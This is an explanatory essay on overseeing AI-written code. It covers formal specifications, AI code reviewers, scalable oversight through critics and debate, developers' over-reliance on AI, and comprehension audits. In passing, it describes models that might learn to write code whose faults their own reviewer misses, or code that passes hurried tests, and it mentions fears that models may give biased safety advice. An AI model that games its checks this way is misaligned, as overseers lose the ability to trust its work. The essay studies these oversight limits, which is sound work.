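Mathematicians now face the same task with proofs written by AI. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean in mathematics. If the code compiles and contains no tricks, it proves the statement written in Lean. A person then has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the one in the manuscript.

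For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the main result. OpenAI never said that it did. The main theorem in one manuscript is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper.

A statement can also look right and be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that, for positive whole numbers, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is too weak, whether about a theorem or the sorting function, is more dangerous because it is easier to prove than the right one.

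An expert can usually check a short Lean statement against the original mathematical statement quickly. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the statement it proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most complicated definitions.

Software is usually harder to specify than mathematics. Mathematicians have often agreed on the exact meaning of a conjecture long before anyone proves it, and that meaning doesn't change. The librarian's request was ambiguous, and she may change her mind about the fee next year.

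### Requirements that resist specification

Some requirements have no precise version that everyone would accept. Hurley and colleagues give the examples of "complete the task safely" and "watch out for nearby cyclists". They also quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" rather than from mistakes in implementing them. If she is right, proving that a program meets its specification would prevent few accidents.

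"Do nothing harmful" is harder still, because it covers harms that nobody has thought of. A company can replace it with narrower rules that a proof can establish, for example that the program never deletes records or contacts other computers. But the purchasing program could obey every rule and still shut out new suppliers, unless someone had thought to include a rule about them.

The rules also become harder to write when a program needs the power to do harm to be useful. A library could ban its fee calculator from sending any messages, but a program that emails borrowers about overdue books needs a rule about which messages it may send, to whom and with what information. To write it, the librarian has to decide whether a reminder that names the book reveals too much about what someone is reading.

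## AI reviewers and the people who rely on them

An AI reviewer can look for faults that nobody thought to cover in a specification. At some companies, AI reviewers now comment on most proposed changes. People then have to decide which comments are right, and how much to trust the code when the reviewer finds nothing.

### What an AI reviewer works from

The simplest AI reviewer receives only the changed lines. If an agent adds `late_fee` to the library's program, the reviewer can follow the calculation but can't tell what `record` does with a borrower's data. A reviewer with access to the whole repository, meaning all the project's files and their history, can read `record` too. If it can also run code, it can test unusual loans. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex and reports that access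 to the repository and the ability to run code helped GPT-5 catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms. The reviewer still can't determine whether a book four days late should cost a dollar or 25 cents, because that depends on what the librarian meant.

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers each proposed change with its title and description, along with a copy of the project. Each reviewer returned a list of findings, most serious first. The reviewers spent most of their turns reading and searching files, and ran code in only about 8% of them. Running code sometimes helped. For a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code. It reported that the code found an ID in only two of the nine livestream pages tested.

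### More faults or fewer false alarms

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct. Recall is the share of the faults in the code that the reviewer finds. Suppose a change contains ten faults, and a team can set its AI reviewer to be cautious or thorough:

| Setting | Comments | Real faults found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% |
| Thorough | 20 | 9 | 45% | 90% |

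The thorough setting finds three more faults, but the developer has to check 20 comments instead of 8, and 11 of the 20 are wrong.

OpenAI put precision first because it expected developers to bypass a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth more than it costs, which they calculate as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

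Suppose checking a comment takes an hour, a false alarm wastes another hour, and a real fault, if missed, would take ten hours to deal with later. A comment with an even chance of being right then saves an average of 0.5 × 10 − 1 − 0.5 × 1, or 3.5 hours. Any comment with more than about an 18% chance of being right is worth making. If the fault would take 1,000 hours to deal with, the threshold falls to 0.2%, so a reviewer of payment software should raise even warnings that are very unlikely to be right. But a developer might then read 500 warnings for each real fault, and would probably stop taking them seriously long before reading that many. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each comment separately.

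OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. It uses automatic checks meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, since false alarms do less harm when no developer has to read them.

### AI review at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's AI reviewer examines every pull request inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, and authors changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. These figures are rough evidence of the reviewer's precision but almost no evidence of its recall, because people can't react to comments it failed to make.

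Even precision is hard to measure. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to judge the comments. Trębacz says in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the post, that these engineers found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when they did not write or maintain the code. Familiarity with the code did not always help, since several comments on Trębacz's own code looked wrong until an hour of investigation showed that the model was right. Some of the quick reactions behind the 80% figure are probably mistaken too, with some correct comments judged wrong and some wrong ones judged correct.

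To measure recall directly, Anthropic reviewed past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible before they reached users. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would be a real gain. But Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, and an engineer at the time would have had to recognise the important comments among the rest.

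### What developers do with AI suggestions

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* examined suggestions on 300 public GitHub projects up to November 2025, counting as a suggestion any replacement code that a change's author could accept directly. AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and human reviewers made 25,673. Authors adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones, which is about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. They did not adopt the other 73,400 or so AI suggestions and 11,200 human ones.

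Many of the unused suggestions were not wrong. In a sample of 383 AI suggestions that had drawn a reply but had not been adopted, the suggested code was incorrect in 28.7%. In another 24%, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the AI reviewer had probably found a real problem. Developers may also have a stronger reason to act on a colleague's suggestion than on an AI reviewer's, because the colleague can often withhold approval.

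AI reviewers look much better when measured by how many of their comments developers mark as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on Python projects. Developers marked as resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of those from the coding tool Cursor, and 54.8% of Codex's. But a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, or accept the advice without marking it. Among 470 unresolved comments that had a reply from the developer who wrote the change, 114 had been accepted. In another 112 cases, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, often for reasons unavailable to the AI reviewer.

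### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

To measure recall, researchers need changes with known faults. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, searched the history of 98 public projects for bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and gave that pull request to AI reviewers. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which came to light later. An AI reviewer succeeded if one of its first five findings identified the known bug.

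| Model | Bugs that people caught before the merge | Bugs that people found only later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Averaged over both halves, the best score rose from 47.7% for a model released in February 2026 to 71.9% for one released in July. Newer models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

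AI reviewers scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from one large company's private code than on changes from public projects. Only 23% of the company's bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% of those in the public projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the public projects during training. Large changes and changes that mixed several kinds of work were harder for AI reviewers, as they are for people.

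Yang and colleagues did not measure precision. Opus 5 returned about six findings per change, and nobody checked whether the findings that didn't match the known bug were real.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured how many known bugs AI reviewers found and how many of their comments were useful. The best systems found only about a third of the bugs in 174 changes, but the researchers mostly tested older or small models. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A company that judged such a reviewer by its developers' reactions could easily be happy with it and not notice how many bugs it missed.

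AI models did most of the judging in both benchmarks, deciding whether each comment identified the known bug. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of these decisions by hand and agreed closely with them. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers classify 60 comments, which included judging whether comments that didn't identify the known bug were useful. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Matching a comment to a known bug is probably easier than deciding whether an unexpected comment has merit, which is what developers have to do at work.

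### Judging a criticism instead of finding the fault

AI review is a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check on their own. People hope that judging a criticism is easier than finding the fault, and the holiday function shows why this is plausible. Most reviewers overlooked its missing check for negative numbers, but if an AI reviewer comments that entering −5 makes the company owe the employee money, a developer can test this within a minute.

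OpenAI tested the idea with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then rated criticisms of the code without knowing their source, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write criticisms that would rate highly. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it also reported far more nonexistent problems than they did.

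In another test, CriticGPT examined answers, most of them not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without criticisms, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison is skewed in CriticGPT's favour because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. Even so, the criticisms seem to have helped people see real problems that others had missed.

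McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code, and CriticGPT could not look at other files. In a large program, a developer may have no one-minute test for a fault. To judge a comment that two distant parts of the program will sometimes change the same record at the same time, she may need to understand both parts. Trębacz's hour-long investigations suggest that this happens in practice.

Debate is a proposed way to make such judgments easier. One model makes a claim about the code, another argues against it, and a person decides which is right. If the first model flags a problem with the shared record, the second might reply that a lock prevents both parts from changing it at once. The first could then point to one line that changes the record without taking the lock. The person then has to check only that line instead of two parts of the program. This works only if the disagreement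 can be narrowed to something small enough to check, and if at least one of the models detects the fault.

McAleese and colleagues suggest that debate may work better than a single round of criticism, but they did not test it on code. They cite experiments in which debate helped judges, but these mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read.

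In simpler, more recent experiments on code, a model criticises a review and then improves it. When Pereira and colleagues had models do this with their own reviews, the share of known bugs found rose by between 3 and 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the AI judge. Yang and colleagues had a second agent improve the reviews of GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the scores by only 1.4 and 3 points on the two halves of the benchmark. AI judges scored both experiments, and no person had to decide between competing arguments. The results therefore show that a second round can improve a review, but they don't show whether it helps people judge one.

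### Faults that several AI reviewers miss

As with human reviewers, adding AI reviewers helps only if they miss different bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol found about 57% of the known bugs on average. If three reviewers each independently had a 57% chance of finding a given bug, at least one would find it 92% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues pooled three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose only to about 61%. Pooled reviews from three different models, two by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, reached about 60%. The agent that combined the reviews may have caused some of the shortfall by discarding correct findings. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that using models from different companies is enough to keep reviewers from missing the same bugs.

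Misleading descriptions are one cause of shared mistakes. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request description both described what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model endorsed it. In a change to Elasticsearch, a search engine, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its standard for correct code and looked for mistakes elsewhere in the file. A coding agent usually writes the description along with the code, so if it is wrong about what its code does, the description may mislead the reviewer in the same way.

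The models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so most of the missed bugs were in files the models had opened. Opus 5 correctly identified the bug in 75% of its reviews.

The risk of shared mistakes seems greatest when one model both writes and reviews the code. OpenAI's writer and reviewer are the same model with different tasks. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, agents were reviewing their own work in 94% of the conversations in which they reviewed AI-written code. Training could increase the risk. If a model is rewarded for code that passes its own review, it may learn to write code whose faults the reviewer misses, much as the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to write code that passed tests by people in a hurry.

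OpenAI looked for signs of this problem. Authors made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written by Codex and 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard these rates as similar and conclude that the reviewer has not become meaningfully weaker on its own code. In a separate test, the reviewer found a larger share of known faults in human code than in Codex's, and its performance dropped more on Codex's code when it had less time to think. An earlier OpenAI reviewer had flagged these known faults and people had confirmed them, so the test left out any fault that the earlier reviewer had missed and could not reveal a blind spot that both reviewers share.

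### Relying on the reviewer and checking it

An AI review also changes how people read code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs with planted faults. Developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4. Those who had GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly commented on the places it had flagged. They reported more minor issues than developers who worked alone, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

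In a third condition, the researchers wrote reviews that listed every planted fault and told the developers that an AI had written the reviews. Even these reviews saved no time, because developers had to interpret each comment and check it against the code. GPT-4 is old now, but this condition imitates a reviewer that finds every planted fault, so its result depends less on the model. It is reassuring that the developers checked the comments, but they were taking part in an experiment and had no queue of other changes waiting.

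By a rough estimate, checking an AI reviewer's comments can take as long as reading the code. The median change in Yang and colleagues' public benchmark was 189 lines, which would take about 57 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. If a developer spends ten minutes on each of Opus 5's six or so findings, she needs about an hour. She can save time by accepting or dismissing comments without investigating them, which relies on the AI reviewer's precision, or by reading only the lines the comments mention, which relies on its recall.

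In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 78% of developers said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews. But at least half the time, 46% worried that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI, and 28% found AI feedback hard or slow to verify. One developer described plausible-looking comments that make no sense but lead people to change the code and introduce new problems. Over-reliance was among the most severe difficulties that developers reported with AI review, along with problems such as imprecise or long-winded comments, and it was the only one of these for which they offered no helpful strategy.

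Trębacz has seen people at OpenAI start to treat the reviewer's approval as evidence that code is safe to release. The company watches for this by counting faults that still get through, and says fewer merged changes have needed later repairs. That decline is encouraging, but the measure, like a count of reverts, leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet.

Reliance may also make people worse at checking the AI. Agarwal and colleagues collected posts by programmers, some of whom report that reviewing AI-written code made them better at spotting subtle bugs. The researchers propose that shallow reviews remove this practice and leave people less familiar with the code, which weakens their next reviews, but they have not measured this effect.

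### Whether people and AI do better together

Some evidence suggests that people and AI review code better together than either does alone. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete criticisms than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary problems than CriticGPT did by itself. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so the people mainly helped by reducing false reports.

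Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark, compared with 71.9% for Opus 5 alone and 50% for people alone. The 50% follows from the benchmark's design, because half of its bugs are ones that people caught before the code was merged. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half, which brings the combined total to 82.1%. The study did not test people and AI reviewing code together, and its data leave out bugs that nobody ever found. Still, people and Opus 5 each caught many bugs that the other missed. People did relatively better on problems that make code hard to maintain, and AI reviewers did relatively better on severe bugs and bugs that make a program unreliable. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which turns human reviewers' comments into tests, also reports that people and AI reviewers bring complementary perspectives.

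How much a team gains from an AI reviewer depends on whether the person keeps checking the code independently. Suppose, as before, that 50 of every 100 changes contain one serious fault and that a person working alone catches half of these faults. Suppose also that an AI reviewer catches 70% of them and that neither rejects sound code.

| Reviewers | Faulty changes approved | Share of approved changes that are faulty |
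|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 25 | 33% |
| AI alone | 15 | 23% |
| Both, working independently | 7.5 | 13% |
| Both, but the person catches only 20% of what the AI misses | 12 | 19% |
| Both, but the person looks only where the AI points | 15 | 23% |

In the last row, the person adds nothing to the number of faults caught, though she might still remove false alarms. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study seem to have moved somewhat closer to that case. A team could try to stay closer to the third row by having the person finish her review before she sees the AI's comments. At the rates above, reading a change of 189 lines and then checking the comments would take her about two hours.

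## Whether developers must show that they understand AI-written code

Even if an AI reviewer is very accurate, there is still the question of whether anyone at the company has to understand the code it approves. Monperrus wants to stop requiring a person to approve every change. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, argues that people have to understand the code they ship because they are accountable for it.

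### Monperrus's case against mandatory review

Monperrus claims that people can't keep up with agents, that agents can meet every aim of code review, and that human review of a routine change is no longer worthwhile.

In a blog post, Monperrus turns the claim about speed into a rule, "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". A developer writes a few hundred careful lines a day and a model writes as many in seconds, so he expects reviewers to fall behind and start approving changes unread. Something like this happened at the company with the productivity target, where silent approvals and unreviewed changes became more common. But agents' output is limited, because companies pay for it and can have them write less. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied got 44% more code and put 43% more labour into reviewing it. Mandatory review therefore seems unstable mainly where managers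 let output grow faster than the amount of review they are willing to pay for.

There is less evidence that agents can meet every aim of review. Monperrus himself writes that, until someone compares agents and people on changes with known faults, claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence". Yang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't show which is better, because they chose its bugs so that people had caught exactly half. To pass on knowledge, Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations whenever a change merges. Kaufman and Murali's participants judged code no more accurately with such explanations, so providing them doesn't ensure that anyone understands the code. Monperrus concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations in which people pick up unwritten knowledge, and suggests replacing them with mentoring and design discussions.

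His claim about cost is easier to test with numbers. Human review of a change pays for itself if

*p* × (1 − *a*) × *h* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the change has a serious fault, *a* is the share of such faults that the AI reviewer catches, *h* is the share of the remaining faults that a person catches, *L* is the cost of a fault that gets through and *C* is the cost of the review. Suppose *p* is 10%, *a* is 70% and *h* is 50%. The person then prevents a serious fault in 1.5% of changes. Reading 61 lines, the median change at the company with the productivity target, takes about 18 minutes and costs about $30 at $100 an hour. The review is worth doing if a missed fault would cost more than $2,000. If the person catches only 20% of what the AI misses, the threshold rises to $5,000.

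On these assumptions, Monperrus is right about many small changes to a website's appearance and wrong about most changes to payment software. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, but someone has to recognise which changes are high-risk. A change to the library's `record` function might look routine and still expose borrowers' reading histories. He suggests that agents could pass a change to a person when they are uncertain, but this fails when they are confidently wrong, as every model was about the misleading comment in Selenium. The formula also leaves out what a reviewer learns from one change that helps her review the next.

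### Ronacher's case from accountability

Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that if machines cannot be accountable for software, people must be, so they need to be able to understand what the machines produce. He doubts that review can really be automated, though he expects machines to review their own code before people see it. Like Monperrus, he foresees people approving the results without much thought.

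The argument needs a further premise, that nobody can be accountable for something they don't understand, and Ronacher himself gives a counterexample. When factories took over weaving, responsibility for bad cloth passed from the individual weaver to the factory as a whole, which replaced the cloth. A software company could likewise compensate its customers without any employee understanding the fault. Replacement works for cloth because customers can see a hole and the factory can supply another piece cheaply. But a library can't retrieve reading histories that strangers have already copied. Ronacher accepts that responsibility might move upwards like this, but says it isn't clear how.

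Making a developer accountable for code doesn't make her able to check it. If she must sign off on 44 changes a month, she has a reason to be careful, but she may lack the time and the knowledge. Ronacher suggests limiting the number of changes that arrive. Pi, an open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from people who aren't already trusted, while another project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting when he wrote.

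The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Monperrus objects to a person approving each change, and Ronacher wants the people responsible for a program to understand it. A company could drop mandatory approvals and still require that understanding if it had a way to test for it.

### Evidence that developers are losing understanding

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers who use AI learn less about the code they produce. The researchers recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly, more than half of whom had been programming for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The researchers randomly gave half the participants a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone received written instructions, could search the web, and had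 up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives it as 17%. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.01). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person without AI would outscore a random person with AI about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

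The gap was widest on questions about finding faults and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors to fix, a median of three compared with one for people with AI. Those errors often involved the ideas that the quiz tested.

Results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
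|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| They asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| They repeatedly had it correct or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| They asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

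These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. The randomised comparison is stronger evidence, but it covers an hour of work with an unfamiliar library. It suggests that developers who rely on AI may never acquire some of the knowledge they need to supervise it, but it doesn't show that experts lose what they already know. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from coding agents, which require less participation than a chat assistant.

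For experts, the evidence is mostly testimony. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, describes this habit in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026). He was an early developer of the proof language Lean, so he can probably read code carefully. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* is mainly about the risk that models will seem to share human aims when they don't. Selsam fears that models may soon give systematically biased advice about how to make AI safe. If he is right about that and about researchers losing ownership of their work, researchers will be less able to notice bad advice just as it becomes more likely.

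Bodkin and colleagues also cite Boris Cherny's scale of AI adoption. Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said in July 2026 that Anthropic was on step 3, where people intervene only for exceptions, and was pushing toward step 4, where AI starts most of the agents itself. Neither step includes a check that anyone understands the result.

### A minimum level of understanding

Anyone who tests developers' understanding has to decide how much is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI system that does it. They describe three abilities and argue that strength in one can't make up for a lack of another.

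- **Verification** means being able to find errors in work that looks right. Someone overseeing the library's program should think of trying a book that is four days late.
- **Reconstruction** means being able to work out the reasoning behind a result without an AI summary. If a borrower complains about a fee, the overseer should be able to trace how the program reached it.
- **Boundary awareness** means recognising when to stop and ask someone else. The overseer should see that only the librarian can say whether the fee for that book is a dollar or 25 cents.

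A developer can meet the threshold without remembering syntax or being able to write the program herself. Lin and colleagues suggest testing software engineers by having them diagnose a planted bug, explain which conditions must always hold, extend the code after giving their reasons, or trace the cause of a past failure, all without AI help. They want people to take such tests regularly because understanding fades without use.

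They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They argue for this but don't measure it, and they give no score at which it would happen. In the experiments on code comprehension, some people understood more of a function than others, but there was no obvious point at which they became useless as reviewers, so a company would have to set its own pass mark.

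Lin and colleagues expect such checks to become less effective if a company rewards speed, with developers typing the same short answer into every prompt that asks for their reasoning, or avoiding a system that prompts them too often. They recommend specific questions, used only when the work is new, uncertain or important. If people still can't reach the threshold, the company should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or move responsibility to someone who can exercise it, because otherwise the person is there mainly to take the blame.

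### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for companies that build the most advanced AI. In a comprehension audit, outside experts question the people responsible for a piece of work. If those people fail the audit, the company cannot release anything that depends on the work.

The auditors first choose a contribution, a piece of work with a single purpose, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. It may include many pull requests or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much of it an AI system wrote. Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team merging far more code while commenting less. They study the code and its records before telling the team, then schedule a meeting soon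 enough that the team has little time to cram.

The meeting resembles the oral examination of a thesis and might last 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. Somebody present must be able to explain each important part, but no single person has to know everything. The auditors ask how a part works, why the team built it that way and how it fails, and follow up on the answers. They try to find out what the team understood when it approved the work, so team members have to say if they learned something later.

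Next, the auditors grade the team on design, the behaviour of the code, the process followed, the main findings and the analysis of results. The team needs a thorough understanding of the first three and good familiarity with the last two. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. The team passes, passes conditionally with a deadline for improvement, or fails, and a single critical gap is enough to fail.

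After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. If a unit keeps failing, it loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. The company is not supposed to discipline individuals, so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

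Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team that fails an audit, in an example that Claude drafted and they edited. The team's program trains a model with many settings, scores the results and automatically passes the best version to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the program, people reviewed every pull request, and the tests pass. The team leader explains the design well. When the auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early, he says the program leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished model could therefore outrank finished ones, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened.

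### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. As with random tests of a program, the chance that *n* contributions chosen at random all pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance *c* of finding at least one failure is therefore

*c* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the number of audits needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*).

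With *f* at 25% and *c* at 99%, this is −4.605 ÷ −0.288, or just over 16, so the company needs 17 audits. The table gives the number for other rates.

| Share of contributions that would fail | For a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The number of audits needed depends on how often staff misunderstand the code they contribute, and hardly at all on the size of the company. A few audits can therefore detect a widespread problem, but they would probably miss a single misunderstood contribution. If a company makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and its staff misunderstand only one, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it, and 90 have a 9% chance. The auditors would have to examine 990 contributions to have a 99% chance.

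A clean record also doesn't prove that developers understand all their code. If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, a company still has about a 17% chance of passing all 17. The formula also assumes that auditors always notice when a developer doesn't understand the code. If they notice only half the time, they would detect a 25% failure rate as 12.5%, and the company would need 35 audits instead of 17.

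Auditors can find failures with fewer audits by following warning signs. If 5% of all contributions would fail but 25% of the suspicious ones would, 17 audits of suspicious work are as likely to find a failure as 90 random ones. Auditing only suspicious work would exaggerate how common failure is across the company, so Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some contributions at random as well.

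### Cost, rehearsal and safety

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which they expect to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding the auditors' initial training. At that rate of about 45 auditor hours per audit, 90 audits would take about 4,100 hours, somewhat less than the 5,000 hours needed to read a million lines once. The estimate leaves out the time developers would have to spend understanding their work in order to pass, which is probably the largest part of the total. A company that lets agents write code faster than its staff can learn it would have to slow down, as Bodkin and colleagues intend. They eventually want governments to require the audits, because the company's competitors might not slow down.

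Developers could rehearse their answers or secretly get them from an AI system. In an early trial by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% did so in the next trial despite explicit warnings, and the researchers finally used screen recordings to make sure that people followed the rule. A live meeting with unpredictable follow-up questions makes cheating harder, but auditors still have to judge whether someone understood the work months ago or learned it just before the meeting. Some preparation would be welcome, because if developers study their code in case of an audit, the company gains understanding even in teams that the auditors never visit. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

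The audits also depend on the auditors' independence and consistency. An auditing firm that relies on an AI company for income has a reason to be lenient. The pilot would have two auditors grade each team separately and would aim for at least 90% agreement, but even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they were grading the right thing.

A team can explain its code well and still be wrong about whether it is safe. The developer of the holiday function could explain the multiplication, the price and the reason for both without considering negative numbers. An auditor might ask about them, but only if she thinks of them. Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor in xz, presumably understood it better than anyone and could have answered other questions about it very well while hiding its purpose.

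The proposed grades separate understanding from good judgment. In a second fictional case, an engineer sees a strange test result, reruns the test under different conditions, gets a normal result and reports only that one. He can describe what he did but admits that he can't justify discarding the first result. His team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit is meant to detect lost understanding, not poor science. A pass is therefore not evidence that the team's report is reliable.

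Conversely, a machine-checked proof can establish that a function always returns a fee between zero and ten dollars even if nobody on the team can explain how the function works. A strict auditor would still fail the team, with some justification, because its members would not know how to update the function if the library changed its rules.

### Smaller changes, risky parts and the law

Companies can also make understanding easier, for example by having agents submit smaller changes. At 200 lines an hour, a change of 400 lines takes two hours to read, longer than SmartBear's recommended limit of 60 to 90 minutes. Four changes of 100 lines take half an hour each, and a developer can take a break between them. The total reading stays the same, however, and splitting the work can hide faults that arise only when the parts run together. A company can also limit the total. A reviewer with four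 hours a day can read 800 lines, so her team could stop its agents once 800 lines are waiting for her.

Another way is to concentrate on the parts where a fault would do the most harm. A company might require two people to understand the code that handles payments and nobody to understand the code that draws buttons. Teams can make this safer by restricting what the less important parts can access. If the button code can't open customer records, a developer who understands that restriction knows the code doesn't touch them without having to read it.

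European law requires a different kind of understanding. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. As Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits. The article also mentions overseers' ability to override a result or stop the system, and the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It does not specify in detail how much overseers must understand.

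Article 14 concerns people who oversee a system in use, and most of them will never see its source code. Suppose a company's hiring program gives every applicant with a short employment record a low default score, as the purchasing program did with new suppliers. An overseer who knows this can set the score aside and read the application herself. She doesn't need to know which file contains the default or whether an agent wrote it. The article doesn't require the company's developers to show that they know these things.
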